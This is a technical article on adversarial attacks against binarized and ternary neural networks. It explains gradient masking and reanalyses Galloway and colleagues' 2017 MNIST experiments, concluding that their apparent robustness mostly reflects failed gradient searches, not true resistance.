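# Adversarial robustness claims for binarized and ternary neural networks

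## What binarized and ternary networks are, and how gradient attacks on them can fail

In a binarized neural network, the weights, and usually the hidden activations, take only two values, such as -1 and +1. In a ternary network, the weights can also be zero. Engineers build both kinds to fit image classifiers into phones and embedded chips, where a full-precision network, which has 32-bit floating-point weights, would need too much memory and power. The idea that such networks might also be harder to fool goes back to Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), who reported in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that networks with binary weights and activations resisted some adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err.

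There is reason to doubt robustness claims for these networks, because the usual attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss, and a function built from two-valued steps has almost no gradient to follow. An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attacker couldn't tell how to change the input, and the resulting accuracy doesn't show which happened.

### Weights with two or three values

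The standard recipe for networks with both binary weights and binary activations comes from Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*. It rests on the sign function:

$$\operatorname{Sign}(r)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A hidden layer takes the ±1 outputs of the layer before it and forms weighted sums with ±1 weights. Batch normalization then recentres and rescales each sum, using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. The sign function turns the result, called the pre-activation, back into ±1. Only the first layer receives ordinary numbers, because its inputs are pixels. This exception matters because an attacker changes the pixels.

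One-bit weights take 1/32 of the memory of 32-bit weights. Multiplying two ±1 values reduces to XNOR, a logic operation that gives 1 when two bits agree, so the hardware can count agreements instead of multiplying and adding. Courbariaux and colleagues report that a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes about 200 slices of a programmable chip, while an XNOR gate takes one. On a graphics processor, their XNOR code ran a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, seven times faster than an unoptimized baseline, with no loss of accuracy.

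Training is more complicated because gradient descent changes each weight by a small amount, which is impossible for a weight that must be -1 or +1. The training program therefore keeps a real-valued latent weight for each binary weight. The forward pass uses the latent weight's sign, while updates apply to the latent weight itself, which Courbariaux and colleagues clip to the range from -1 to 1. The binary weight flips once enough small updates have moved the latent weight across zero. The latent weights can be discarded after training.

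Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, distinguished networks that binarize only the weights from networks that also binarize the inputs to each layer. They also added a scaling factor, $\alpha$. For a filter $W$ of $n$ real weights, they chose the binary filter $B$ and positive number $\alpha$ that minimize $\|W-\alpha B\|^2$. The best $B$ is the sign of $W$, and the best $\alpha$ is the mean absolute weight, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |W_i|$. It is less clear whether the scaling factor helps, since *Elastic-Link for Binarized Neural Network* (2021) cites a 2019 finding that it adds no accuracy when batch normalization follows every convolution.

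Ternary networks also need a threshold. Li, Zhang and Liu (2016), in *Ternary Weight Networks*, set a weight to +1 if it exceeds $\Delta$, to -1 if it falls below $-\Delta$, and to 0 in between. Finding the best $\Delta$ exactly is slow, so they assumed uniformly or normally distributed weights and approximated $\Delta$ as about 0.7 times the mean absolute weight. The scaling factor is the mean absolute value of the weights whose magnitude exceeds $\Delta$. *Loss-aware Weight Quantization of Deep Networks* (2018) describes a variant called trained ternary quantization, which learns separate scales for the positive and negative weights.

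A ternary weight takes two bits, a 16-fold saving over a 32-bit weight. That is twice the storage of a binary weight, but a ternary 3×3 filter can take 19,683 patterns, compared with 512 for a binary one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Li and colleagues measured 65.4% accuracy for a full-precision ResNet-18, 61.8% for the ternary version and 57.5% for the version with binary weights. All three kept real-valued activations.

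### Adversarial examples and the three standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes can fool a classifier because networks are too linear. When someone adds $\delta$ to the input of a unit that computes $w^\top x$, the output shifts by $w^\top\delta$. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the shift is largest when $\delta=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$. It then equals $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight of $m$, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the output.

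The same calculation applies to binary weights. In a fully connected first layer with ±1 weights, $m$ is exactly 1, so changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 can shift a unit's sum by up to 78.4.

A distance measures how much an attack changes an input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the three common ones: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is an $L_\infty$ limit unless another distance is named, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

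The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, this single step raised a shallow classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9%.

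Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\eta$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\!\left(x^t+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only the loss gradient would do much better. The conjecture made PGD the default test of robustness, but its evidence came from networks with usable gradients, so it gives little support for relying on PGD for networks without them.

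Mądry and colleagues also put PGD inside the training loop. Their version of adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked inputs correctly, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

with PGD approximating the inner maximum.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their $L_2$ attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

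$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\!\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\,-\kappa\Big)$$

The $Z$ values are the logits, the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. The constant $\kappa$ sets how confident the network should be in its wrong answer, and a binary search finds a suitable $c$. Because $f$ uses logits, its gradient does not vanish when the softmax saturates near 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner first used the attack against defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and achieved a 100% success rate.

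That reversal shows why adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack, is an upper limit on true robustness. A better attack can only lower that share, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

### Why the true gradient is zero

In a network whose hidden activations all pass through the sign function, each first-layer unit splits the space of images along a flat boundary and outputs +1 on one side and -1 on the other. With $k$ such units there are at most $2^k$ output patterns, and the later layers depend on the image only through this pattern. Changing a pixel without crossing a boundary therefore leaves every logit unchanged. The network is piecewise constant, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero everywhere except on the boundaries, where it does not exist. The chain rule gives the same result, since every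 path from pixel to loss contains a factor $\operatorname{Sign}'(r)=0$.

The attacks make no progress with this gradient. FGSM adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of zero, which is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, only the distance term still has a nonzero gradient, and minimizing that term shrinks the perturbation toward zero.

A zero gradient does not make the network robust. Suppose a classifier has one input and decides by $\operatorname{Sign}(x-0.5)$. The gradient is zero at both $x=0.51$ and $x=0.99$, but a change of just over 0.01 flips the decision for the first input, while the second needs just over 0.49. Robustness depends on the distance to the nearest boundary where the answer changes, which the gradient does not measure because it describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the input.

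Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, made the same point for a related family of classifiers, which turn their inputs into bits and look up the bit patterns in memory. If the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an attacker with a budget of 0.07 can push the input (0.34, 0.74) across only two of them, and so can change at most two bits. If no threshold were within reach, the input would be provably safe. Adding more thresholds per pixel shrinks the safe regions, and in their MNIST experiments it could raise attack success substantially while ordinary accuracy barely changed.

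The zero gradient comes from the sign activations, though, not from the binary weights. A network with binary or ternary weights and ordinary real-valued activations, such as the ReLU (which passes positive values and zeroes negative ones), is piecewise linear and generally has a nonzero gradient. If gradient attacks fail on such a network, the failure must have another cause.

### The surrogate gradient

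Training runs into the same wall as the attacker, and gets over it with a made-up derivative, the surrogate gradient. The commonest is the straight-through estimator. Write $q=\operatorname{Sign}(r)$ and let $g_q$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $q$. Courbariaux and colleagues then use

$$g_r=g_q\cdot 1_{|r|\le 1},$$

which copies the gradient through unchanged when $r$ lies between -1 and 1 and blocks it otherwise. This is the derivative of the hard tanh function, $\max(-1,\min(1,r))$: the forward pass uses the step, and the backward pass pretends it was a ramp. Leaving out the cut-off made their networks significantly worse.

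An attacker can use the same trick to get a non-zero direction for FGSM or PGD, but a method that works for training on average over many batches may still give the wrong direction for one image. A unit with a pre-activation of 0.01 and a unit at 0.9 both get a slope of 1, although the second needs a change ninety times as large to flip. A unit at 1.1 gets a slope of zero, although it is barely harder to flip than the one at 0.9. Hard tanh is also only one choice. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia, 2020), for instance, made the blocking of gradients adaptive.

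### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for this general problem, in which a defence leaves a model without useful gradients but adversarial examples still exist. The paper gets around such defences with a transfer attack. The attacker queries the target for labels, trains a smooth substitute model on them, attacks the substitute with FGSM and sends the resulting examples to the target. The target does not need to have a gradient, and the method works on decision trees. After 800 queries, it fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of attempts and one hosted by Google on 88.94%, at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

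One experiment in that paper shows masking. A network trained on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon=0.15$ and then attacked at 0.3 misclassified 10.12% of the examples computed from its own gradient, but 38.54% of those computed on a substitute model. The attacker who knew less about the network succeeded almost four times as often, which should not happen if the white-box attack is working.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three kinds of gradient problem that can make gradient attacks fail. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a component is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary between evaluations because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use, typically because the computation is very deep.

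Binarized networks can suffer from all of these. The sign function shatters gradients, and drawing binary weights at random on every pass makes them stochastic. Vanishing gradients are easier to miss. Galloway and colleagues noticed that their binary networks without a scaling factor produced logits about four times as large as normal, and suspected that both these large logits and the discontinuity of the sign function were masking gradients.

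The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. With two classes and a logit gap of 5, the true class's probability falls short of 1 by about 0.0067. If the gap is four times as large, the shortfall is only about 0.000000002. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that away, so the true class's part of the gradient becomes exactly zero. This can happen even in networks with real-valued activations.

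How would an evaluator notice? Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still falls short of 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none;
- a larger budget does not bring more success.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) ran such checks on binarized networks in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* and got mixed results. More PGD iterations did not make the attack more successful, and examples transferred from a full-precision network succeeded more often than direct attacks. Both results suggest gradient masking. However, a larger perturbation budget raised the success rate, as it would on a network without masking. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this increase to PGD's random first step.

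They then argued by elimination that the fault must be vanishing or exploding gradients, since their networks contained no randomness and could be trained from scratch. For networks with binary activations, the second reason does not fully support that conclusion. Successful training shows that the surrogate gradient is good enough for adjusting weights, which is a weaker requirement than pointing toward the nearest boundary for a particular image.

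A clean result on the checklist is also inconclusive. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers were treating the signs as a sufficient test anyway.

### Getting around a masked gradient

To attack networks with shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the unmodified network on the forward pass and replace the component that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and the straight-through estimator is its simplest case. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. In their tests, using the approximation on both passes was either useless or many times less effective, presumably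 because the attacker was then targeting a different network.

An attacker who runs PGD through a binarized network's own training code already has this remedy, because the backward pass uses the straight-through estimator. Whether hard tanh approximates the sign function well enough remains an open question.

For random defences the remedy is averaging. If $t$ stands for the random draw, the attacker uses

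$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_t\,[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

and estimates the right-hand side from a number of samples at every step. With sign activations, averaging alone achieves nothing, because an average of zeros is zero. The attacker has to combine it with a surrogate.

Athalye and colleagues tested their methods, which also include a change of variables for vanishing and exploding gradients, on nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The methods defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which was not among the seven, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at $\varepsilon=0.031$.

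An attacker can also search without gradients. Coutinho and colleagues used simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck, and guided it only by the classifier's scores. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, took advantage of the two-valued units by searching with integer programming. A flat loss surface does not stop these searches the way it stops PGD, but they are slower than a few dozen gradient steps, and a failed search does not prove robustness unless it was exhaustive.

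## The 2017 MNIST experiments that reported binarized networks resist attack

Galloway and colleagues posted their study in 2017 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from the same conference, but binarized networks weren't among them. Readers can still do much of the same checking with the tables in Galloway's study, which give white-box and black-box results for the same kinds of network at the same budget.

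### Why binarization might help

The study started from the linearity hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples. They argued that linear behaviour makes a network easy to train but also easy to attack, and that a more nonlinear model might resist attack if someone could train it. Binarized networks seemed to offer that nonlinearity with little computation, because a sign function jumps between two values instead of rising linearly like a ReLU. Galloway and colleagues also suspected that whatever makes these networks hard to train would make them hard to attack in repeated small steps.

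Their second reason was regularization, which means restricting a network so that it doesn't fit quirks of its training data. Allowing each weight only two values restricts the network severely, so it might learn a simpler boundary between the classes. But Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that generic regularization such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not make networks significantly less vulnerable.

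Evidence for the linearity hypothesis is mixed. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) added support from controlled experiments. But Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described classes of images for which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points where a network's output bends along a line, and found more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, came to think that linear behaviour alone does not cause adversarial examples.

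There is a bigger problem for the argument, which is that nonlinearity can defeat the attacker's gradient without protecting the network. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined $\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$ as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at $x$ predicts. The change in loss that an attacker can cause then satisfies

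$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta^\top\nabla L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The gradient at $x$ gives information only about the first term on the right. In a network with sign activations, that term is zero almost everywhere, so any damage an attacker could do comes from $\gamma$.

Qin and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training made the loss more linear. On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ was around 10 for networks trained against one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained against four or more. If nonlinearity protected networks, one would expect stronger training to make the loss less linear.

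### One scalar removes the advantage

The study used a small network with three convolutional layers from the tutorials of CleverHans, a software library of attacks. Galloway and colleagues compared three versions:

- **A** is full-precision.
- **B** has both weights and activations of ±1 in its hidden layers.
- **C** has the same binary weights and activations as B, but it also multiplies the output of each hidden layer's ReLU by a small learned number, such as 0.01, to offset the large sums that ±1 values produce.

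The first layer has 64, 128 or 256 kernels, the small filters that slide across the image, and each later layer has twice as many. In B and C the first layer keeps floating-point weights and activations. The linear argument therefore still applies to the layer that receives the attacker's pixels, and binarization can only help in later layers, where a sign function removes any shift too small to push a pre-activation across zero. Galloway and colleagues trained B and C with the straight-through estimator as the surrogate gradient.

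The table gives their MNIST results for the largest networks, averaged over four training runs. The first column of figures is the error rate on unaltered images, and the rest are accuracies on adversarial examples. For the last column, the attacker computed the FGSM examples on a different network.

| Model (256 kernels) | Clean error | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.2 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
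|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-precision | 1.1% | 74% | 34% | 17% | 73% |
| B, binary | 2.3% | 89% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| C, binary with learned scalar | 1.2% | 73% | 37% | 16% | 54% |

Against white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, B kept 78% accuracy without any defence training, while A kept only 17%. C, which is also binary and differs from B by a single scalar, kept 16%. Binary weights and activations therefore can't be enough to explain B's robustness.

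B's accuracy also changes oddly. When the budget tripled from 0.1 to 0.3, A's accuracy fell 57 points and B's fell only 11. FGSM leaves an image unchanged at any budget if its gradient rounds to zero, so a large share of such images would produce this kind of plateau. B's accuracy at ε = 0.3 also rose with width, from 59% with 64 kernels to 70% with 128 and 78% with 256, while A's fell slightly. Wider layers sum more ±1 values and can produce larger logits, so this would also fit a saturated softmax, though the study doesn't report logit sizes for the wider networks.

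However, the comparison with C doesn't establish how fragile B is, because C isn't simply B with its outputs rescaled. Galloway and colleagues trained C separately, and it made about half as many errors on clean images. Finding out how fragile B is takes an attack on B itself that doesn't need B's gradient.

### The black-box attack does better than the white-box one

For each target network, Galloway and colleagues trained a substitute with 200 hidden ReLU units, starting from 150 images held back from the test set. They then generated FGSM examples on the substitute at ε = 0.3 and used them to attack the target.

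As expected, the transferred black-box attack did much less damage to A and C than the white-box attack. But it did more damage to B, whose accuracy fell to 39%, half of what it had been under the white-box attack. The smaller B networks also did worse under the transferred attack, with accuracies of 46% instead of 59% with 64 kernels and 55% instead of 70% with 128. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign, and among the networks without adversarial training only B shows it.

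So B's true robustness at this budget is at most 39%, and probably well below that, because the transferred attack is weak. It left A at 73%, whereas white-box FGSM reduced A to 17%. B had looked strongest, but it was the weakest of the three networks on the only test here that doesn't rely on the target's gradient.

The results of adversarial training give another reason to distrust the white-box figures for B. When Galloway and colleagues added FGSM examples to the last five epochs of training, the accuracy of B with 256 kernels under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3 dropped from 78% to 58%, which suggests that the training made the network less robust. Under transferred FGSM, the same training appeared to raise accuracy from 39% to 50%, although it made little difference at the two smaller sizes. They suspected that the latent weights had already moved too far from zero by then for many signs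 to flip. That may explain why the training helped so little, but not why accuracy fell under one attack and rose under the other.

Gupta and Ajanthan later found the same reversal in binarized ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Warnings about it were standard by 2026. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, published that year, describes the apparent resistance of heavily quantized networks as a false sense of security and reports that transfer attacks are often more successful against them than against full-precision networks.

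### Large logits and a broken gradient

Galloway and colleagues acknowledged the gradient masking and proposed two mechanisms for it: model B's logits, about four times too large at 64 kernels, saturate the softmax, and the sign function makes the gradient discontinuous.

The logits grow because weights and activations of ±1 are much larger than the values in an ordinary trained network. Galloway and colleagues compared the effect to defensive distillation, a retraining defence that also produces large logits and that Carlini and Wagner defeated. The defender trains a first network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$, often 100, before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature. Training compensates for the division by making the logits about $T$ times larger, and they stay that large when the defender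 deploys the second network at a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit norm of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence resisted both FGSM and the attack they had first tested it against. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, responded by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. With two other small changes, their attack made the network assign the wrong class they had chosen to 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so distillation had not improved security.

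The analogy is good but not exact. A factor of four is far smaller than a factor of about eighty. The explanation is also incomplete even for distillation, since Carlini and Wagner noted that FGSM still failed against distilled networks after the division by $T$, and they could not explain why. Others later tried rescaling the logits of binarized networks directly.

Galloway and colleagues examined how softmax temperature affects the binarized network B, using a single image of the digit 1. The direction of perturbation that led to an adversarial example reversed somewhere between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7. They saw no such effect in the full-precision network. Changing the temperature cannot change which logit is largest, so it cannot change any classification. An attack direction that depends on temperature is therefore unreliable, though the evidence for this reversal comes from only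 one image.

They also proposed a second mechanism, a discontinuous gradient, which rescaling doesn't fix. To demonstrate it, they trained tiny networks on the logical AND of two inputs, with two units in each of three hidden layers, and binarized only the middle layer. The binarized network learned a sensible decision boundary, but the derivative of its output with respect to an input had sharp edges and peaks and kept changing shape during training, while the full-precision network's derivative was smooth. With four units per layer, the binarized network's derivative almost disappeared outside two small regions, and even there it gave poor information about direction.

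An attacker who followed that derivative would soon be guessing, even for inputs right next to the boundary. Galloway and colleagues argued that the binarized network's boundary also fit the true function better and was therefore less open to attack. This repeats their regularization argument, and a two-input toy problem is weak evidence that it holds for networks that classify images.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

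The study's best evidence that deterministic binarized networks resist attack comes from the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack, which works on logits and so should not be stopped by a saturated softmax. Galloway and colleagues ran it on the MNIST test images, targeting every wrong digit, for 90,000 attempts in all. After 100 iterations, nearly all the full-precision networks had zero accuracy, and the best, which was adversarially trained, had 1.8%. The binarized network B had 22% accuracy with 256 kernels but only 7% with 64.

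After 1,000 iterations of the attack, the largest B had an accuracy of 19%, about the same as the earlier figure given a margin of three points on each. Adversarial training had raised B's accuracy to 29% at 100 iterations, but that network also fell to 19% after 1,000. The 1,000-iteration attacks took about a hundred times as long as training the networks without PGD, which Galloway and colleagues offered as a sign of how much effort an attacker would need.

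But the 19% cannot be robustness, because the attack has no distance limit. B classifies almost 98% of clean test images correctly, so it assigns plenty of images to every target digit. An attacker who can change a picture of a 7 without limit can always turn it into one of those images. True accuracy under unlimited change is therefore zero, and the 19% is the share of images on which the search failed. Athalye and colleagues also list an unlimited attack that falls short of 100% success as a warning sign.

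The result does show that gradient descent fails more often on B than on A, even without the softmax. The most obvious explanation is the discontinuous gradient. B may also need somewhat larger changes. The attack's average $L_2$ distance on B was about 3.2, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 1.76 for a random target on their own full-precision MNIST network. However, the networks differ, and a search that wanders will also end up further from its starting point, so the distances don't distinguish between the two explanations.

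### Adversarially trained networks

Galloway and colleagues trained A and C against 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 for the last five epochs, then attacked them with FGSM at the same ε. With 64 kernels, A was well ahead, at 80% accuracy to C's 67%, but C caught up as the networks grew. A and C scored 83% and 74% with 128 kernels, and 85% and 86% with 256. Both stayed above 96% under transferred FGSM, so the white-box attack was stronger here, as it should be.

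This finding is useful to anyone who wants a small robust classifier, because with enough kernels, binarizing the network didn't measurably reduce its performance. However, the test used a weaker attack than the training did. Networks trained to withstand 40 steps of PGD should withstand a single FGSM step, and the study doesn't report how they performed against PGD itself.

MNIST may also have made the task easier than it looks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that its pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so thresholding each pixel near the middle would undo most perturbations of 0.3. The 2018 follow-up by Galloway and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network had learned this thresholding. All but three of its 32 first-layer kernels were close to zero, and the other three each had a single nonzero element, so the layer did little more than scale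 and threshold the pixels. C could have learned to do the same, because its first layer isn't binarized, and its robustness would then come from the floating-point part of the network.

### What the authors conceded and still claimed

In their abstract, Galloway and colleagues warn that without the scalar, binarized networks mask gradients much as defensive distillation does, and give a false notion of security. They also conclude that binarization brings no substantial gain against single-step attacks. They call the 78% in their FGSM results an outlier and offer an explanation for it, rather than claiming it as evidence of robustness.

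The 2017 paper still claimed that very low precision improves robustness against some attacks and that, at worst, binarized networks perform on par with full-precision ones. For deterministic networks, the evidence of improved robustness comes from the Carlini-Wagner runs, where the networks kept some accuracy because the attack's search failed. The strongest figures came from networks that redraw one layer's binary weights at random on every pass. The data support the paper's summary that "difficulty in training leads to difficulty when attacking", but a network that is difficult to attack with one method does not necessarily have fewer adversarial examples. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) similarly reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks keep more accuracy than full-precision ones under gradient attacks at small budgets, and attributes this to distorted gradients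 and numerical instability.

Galloway and colleagues' own MNIST transfer results contradict the claim that binarized networks are "on par" with full-precision ones. Without adversarial training, C trailed A by 19 to 28 points depending on size, and B by 23 to 34. They described this as a moderate advantage for full precision. The networks reached parity only after PGD training, and under white-box attack only the largest ones did.

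They also reported that binarized networks were slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to regularization. With 256 kernels, C scored 21% and A 22% under transferred FGSM. After FGSM training, C scored 28% and A 19%. C's lead is hard to interpret because the perturbation budget of 0.3 is about ten times what Mądry and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10, and random guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

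In a follow-up, Galloway and colleagues tested the effect of regularization separately from masking. They trained logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for a linear model, so masking can't affect the result. Under attack at ε = 0.1, the full-precision version kept 81% accuracy, while three versions with one-bit weights kept 34%, 56% and 67%. Weights of six to eight bits gave the best results, close to 85%. Some reduction in precision may have helped a little, but binary weights hurt. The experiment doesn't test binary activations, since the model has no hidden layer.

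The follow-up also tested ResNet-18 networks with one-bit weights and activations on ImageNet. The attack used 32-bit gradients to limit gradient masking. At a budget of 2/255, FGSM raised top-one error to 96.8% for the binarized network and 97.9% for the full-precision one. The binarized network did worse on top-five error, at 86.4% against 83.5%. In the same paper, Galloway and colleagues still described their 2017 result as showing that binarized networks were "equally or more robust".

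## Random binarization of weights at test time

Galloway and colleagues got the highest accuracies in their 2017 MNIST study by redrawing the weights of a network's third convolutional layer on every forward pass. They did this with their scaled binary network, which has binary weights and activations in its hidden layers. An attacker who adjusts an image over successive gradient steps is therefore working on a different network at each step.

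### How the random layer works

Each binary weight depends on the latent weight $w$ that remains from training. The program sets the binary weight to +1 with probability

$$p=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{w+1}{2}\right)\right)$$

and to -1 otherwise. This function is called the hard sigmoid. A latent weight of 0.5 becomes +1 on three passes out of four, while a latent weight of 1 or more becomes +1 every time. Courbariaux and colleagues had used the same kind of draw in training. Galloway and colleagues kept drawing at test time, as a possible defence against iterative attacks. Their random networks needed three to four times as many epochs of training as deterministic binary ones.

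For a latent weight $w$ between -1 and 1, the binary weight has a mean of $p-(1-p)=w$ and a variance of $1-w^2$. The random layer therefore has full-precision weights on average, with noise from the binary draw that is largest for weights near zero. Galloway and colleagues observed that latent weights tend to move toward -1 and 1 as training converges, which would make the layer less random, but they didn't report how random it was after training.

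### Accuracy under attack

The table compares the random networks with deterministic binary ones. The Carlini-Wagner columns give accuracy after 100 iterations, and the deterministic network in them is B, the version without a learned scalar. In the transfer columns, the attacker used FGSM at ε = 0.3 on a substitute model, and both networks had the learned scalar and were trained with PGD.

| Kernels | Clean error, random | Carlini-Wagner, random | Carlini-Wagner, deterministic | Transfer, random | Transfer, deterministic |
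|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8% | 71% | 7% | 56% | 95% |
| 128 | 5% | 57% | 12% | 68% | 96% |
| 256 | 3% | 46% | 22% | 78% | 96% |

With 64 kernels, the random network kept ten times as much accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack as the deterministic one. After 1,000 iterations, its accuracy had fallen from 71% to 38%, still double the 19% of the largest deterministic network. The random network was less accurate on clean images, where the deterministic network with the scalar had an error rate of only 1.2% to 1.3%. The paper's results table lists the best network without adversarial training, but the conclusion labels it as adversarially trained, so it isn't clear which is correct.

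As with the deterministic networks, the attack has no distance limit, so the 71% measures how often the search failed and not true robustness.

The effect of width suggests why it failed. A unit in the random layer adds up $n$ products of random weights and ±1 inputs. If $n$ doubles and the weights and inputs agree as often as before, the mean of the sum doubles but its noise grows by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, so wider networks are less noisy relative to their signal. Less noise makes inputs easier to classify and adversarial examples easier to find, which would explain why clean errors fell from 8% to 3% as the networks grew, and why accuracy under attack fell from 71% to 46%.

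The order reverses under transfer attacks, where the 64-kernel network is the weakest of the three. These attacks don't use the target's gradients, so noise in those gradients can't protect the target.

### Averaging out the noise

An attacker can reduce the noise by computing the gradient on several draws of the weights before moving the image. Take the gradient for a single pixel. Draw $i$ gives $g_i=\bar g+n_i$, where $\bar g$ is the mean over all draws and $n_i$ is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $k$ draws leaves the mean unchanged, while the variance becomes

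$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i\right)=\frac{1}{k^2}\cdot k\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt k$, and halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

Suppose the mean gradient is 0.2 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is correct 58% of the time with a single draw. Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, and the sign is then correct 84% of the time. With 100 draws, these figures are 0.1 and 98%. The attacker only needs enough draws to make the noise small compared with the mean, and that number doesn't depend on how many networks are possible, even though a layer with a thousand random weights has $2^{1000}$ versions.

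Even an attacker who uses one draw per step gets some averaging, because the steps add up. In the same example, 100 steps move the pixel a net 16 steps in the right direction, give or take 10. After 1,000 steps, the net movement is 159 steps, give or take 31, if the mean gradient stays the same and the pixel doesn't reach a limit.

Galloway and colleagues explained their result by saying that an attack with $n$ steps faces an ensemble of $n$ networks, which sends the attacker on a "wild goose chase". The comparison with an ensemble is reasonable, but it implies that a long enough attack will find a direction that works on most of the networks. Accuracy fell from 71% to 38% between 100 and 1,000 iterations, which fits that implication, and nothing suggests that it had stopped falling at 1,000.

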